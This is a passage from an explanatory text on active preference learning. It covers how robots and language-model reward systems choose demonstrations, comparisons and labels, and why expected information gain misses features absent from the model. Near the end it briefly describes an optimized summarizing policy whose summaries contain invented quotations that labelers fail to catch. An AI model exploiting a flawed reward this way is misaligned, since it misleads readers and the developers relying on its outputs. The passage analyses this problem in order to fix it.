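The improvement depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When it weighted them all equally, the ones that followed an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the others. When it applied the special weighting in every condition, the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. But that weighting is justified only with information about what the person was attending to, and participants who had only watched the robot often misidentified the problem. Much of the explanation's value may therefore come from helping the robot interpret the next demonstration. The explanation did not significantly reduce workload, and participants were as likely to prefer watching the robot's attempt as getting an explanation.

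### Comparisons instead of more demonstrations

A person who had trouble demonstrating something may have the same trouble again. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used the detection method from their earlier paper to choose preference comparisons, which require only a choice between two paths.

The robot keeps what it learned about features that the demonstrations showed well. It pulls the weights of irrelevant features toward zero. For neglected features, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally probable. This last step matters because the demonstrations may have left a narrow posterior around a wrong weight, much as 10,000 comparisons did in the length example. A question about that weight would then seem to offer little information. Once the robot discards that posterior, expected information gain is higher for pairs of paths that differ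 in the neglected feature.

The researchers tested 20 combinations of scene and neglected features in simulation. On average, the method recovered 13.0% more reward than standard active preference learning after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where the robot carries a utensil near a stove and a person. When the robot wrongly classified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and performed worse until new answers replaced that evidence.

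The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 people, both the revised prior and these explanations significantly improved the reward learned from ten comparisons, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. Average physical demand was 3.8, compared with 31.7 for the demonstrations in the earlier study, but overall workload did not differ significantly.

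However, people who focus only on the distance to the laptop provide no information about how much it matters compared with keeping the cup upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward later declined. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the neglected features become clearer.

Both papers assume that the robot already has a list of candidate features. The robot can compute the variance of laptop distance only because someone put laptop distance on the list. The language model in the first paper can remove features from the list but not add any. Its instructions are to reject a feature whose importance is unclear, so it might drop the distance to a bowl that is the owner's heirloom. The participants in both studies also heard all the objectives in advance, and the explanations always named the right feature.

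Low variance can also mislead the robot. If a map has no lava, every demonstration crosses zero lava squares, and the robot could take the zero variance as evidence that the demonstrator was carefully avoiding lava.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A language model's responses have no short list of features to ask about, so developers usually ask for a judgment of the whole response. Xu and colleagues send their reward model's uncertain pairs to a stronger judge and use the verdicts directly in training. Their policy writes four responses to each prompt, and each response's training signal is its average predicted lead over the other three. For an uncertain pair, the judge's verdict replaces the reward model's prediction. A win counts as a probability near 100%, and a tie as 50%.

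They use only epistemic uncertainty to decide which pairs to send to the judge, because they expect a judge to add little where people's preferences vary. On RewardBench, sending 24.1% of the pairs raised accuracy from 87.3% to 90.6%. The judge alone reached 92.3%, so sending about a quarter of the pairs gave two-thirds of the gain from sending them all.

The savings in time were smaller because the judge took longer on uncertain pairs. Judging 24.1% of the pairs took 540 seconds when they were chosen by uncertainty and 361 seconds when they were chosen at random, compared with 1,113 seconds for all of them. In about 540 seconds, the judge could handle 42.5% of the pairs if they were chosen at random, but accuracy was only 89.1%, so choosing by uncertainty was still more accurate for the same amount of time.

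Xu and colleagues did not train the reward model on the judge's verdicts, so it would keep needing the judge for the same kinds of pairs. They suggest training on the verdicts and also sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators. A stronger judge can fix errors in reasoning or knowledge, but a judge given only the original news article will also lack the information in the correction.

### Choosing which responses to label

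Gleave and Irving found no benefit from labeling the comparisons on which their ensemble disagreed most. Later experiments let the system choose among many responses to each prompt, and some of them needed far fewer labels.

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) drew 100 responses to each prompt from a small Gemini model and chose two for a simulated rater to compare. They estimated uncertainty using ten small heads on a shared backbone. One method chose the pair whose predicted preference varied most across the heads. It did well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept gathering information about responses already known to be poor.

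The best method, double Thompson sampling, picks one head at random and takes the response it scores highest, then picks heads at random until one scores a different response highest. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best. With about 3,000 comparisons, this method matched the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. It also did much better than the best method that used only point scores.

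Two years later, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) reported in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that a policy with 9 billion parameters needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary training on 200,000. They expect the saving to reach a factor of 1,000 at a million comparisons, but this is an extrapolation. Uncertainty estimates account for only part of the saving, because the algorithm also updates the policy and the reward model after every batch and adds a small bonus to each training signal to prevent a collapse in performance.

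*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) tested several selection methods on responses from 30 language models, with another language model as the judge. It used the labeled pairs to train a reward model and to train a policy directly with DPO. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on four policy benchmarks and on RewardBench 2, where scores range from 0 to 1.

| How the method chooses a pair | Policy benchmarks | RewardBench 2 |
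|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the preference | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One response sampled as best, one as worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large Qwen model against a small one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 on the policy benchmarks and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was no better than choosing at random for the reward model, and worse for the policy. Double Thompson sampling, which did best in the 2024 experiments, was worse than random for both. It tends to pair two strong responses, which helps in finding the best of 100 but gives DPO little contrast to learn from. The last method needs no uncertainty estimates or labels because it assumes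 that the larger model's response is better. It produced the best policies with DPO but much worse reward models, and it did poorly with two other training algorithms.

The two methods that look for large differences in quality produced better policies with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original full dataset. The methods save labels but not computation, because 30 models must first respond to every prompt. Saving labels is most valuable when they come from expensive experts, but the experiments used no human labelers.

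### Questions that the model has no reason to ask

Expected information gain is an average over the rewards that the system can represent, so it does not include the value of discovering something outside them. Suppose the two $7 daytime flights in Alice's second question land at different airports, one of them two hours from the city, and the assistant has no feature for the airport. It predicts a 50–50 choice whatever her reward is, so the expected information gain is zero and the assistant will never choose this question.

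Yet the answers could expose the gap, as unanimous readers did in the length example. If the developer asks ten travelers, the model gives a probability of about 1 in 500 that all of them will choose the same flight. Pairs of summaries that a reward model scores equally could serve the same purpose.

Ordinary questions can instead make the system more certain without fixing the omission. Mindermann and colleagues ran an experiment in which the true reward depended on interactions between features, but the system modeled it as a simple weighted sum. The answers narrowed the posterior, yet the system performed badly in new environments. They also point out that no query can reveal the value of a feature that is absent from the training environment, and propose choosing the environments as well as the questions. For Alice's first robot, that would mean adding unfamiliar terrain to the map before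 asking her about routes.

For the summarizing assistant, the equivalent is to show labelers the optimized policy's summaries, which contain invented quotations, next to the article. The labelers also need instructions to check the quotations. Without them, a developer who selected better pairs would only collect the same mistaken preference faster. But a developer will write that instruction only after suspecting that quotations are a problem.

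A developer can ask open-ended questions without already suspecting what is missing. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first name the features it is uncertain about and ask whether they matter. The developer could also ask what is missing from the list, or what a reader would change about a summary and why. A reader might mention that the newspaper has corrected the article being summarized. That answer would not help the reward model until the developer added corrections to its inputs.

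Expected information gain is low for evenly matched pairs and cannot be computed for open questions. A developer who wants answers to either has to reserve part of the labeling budget for them.
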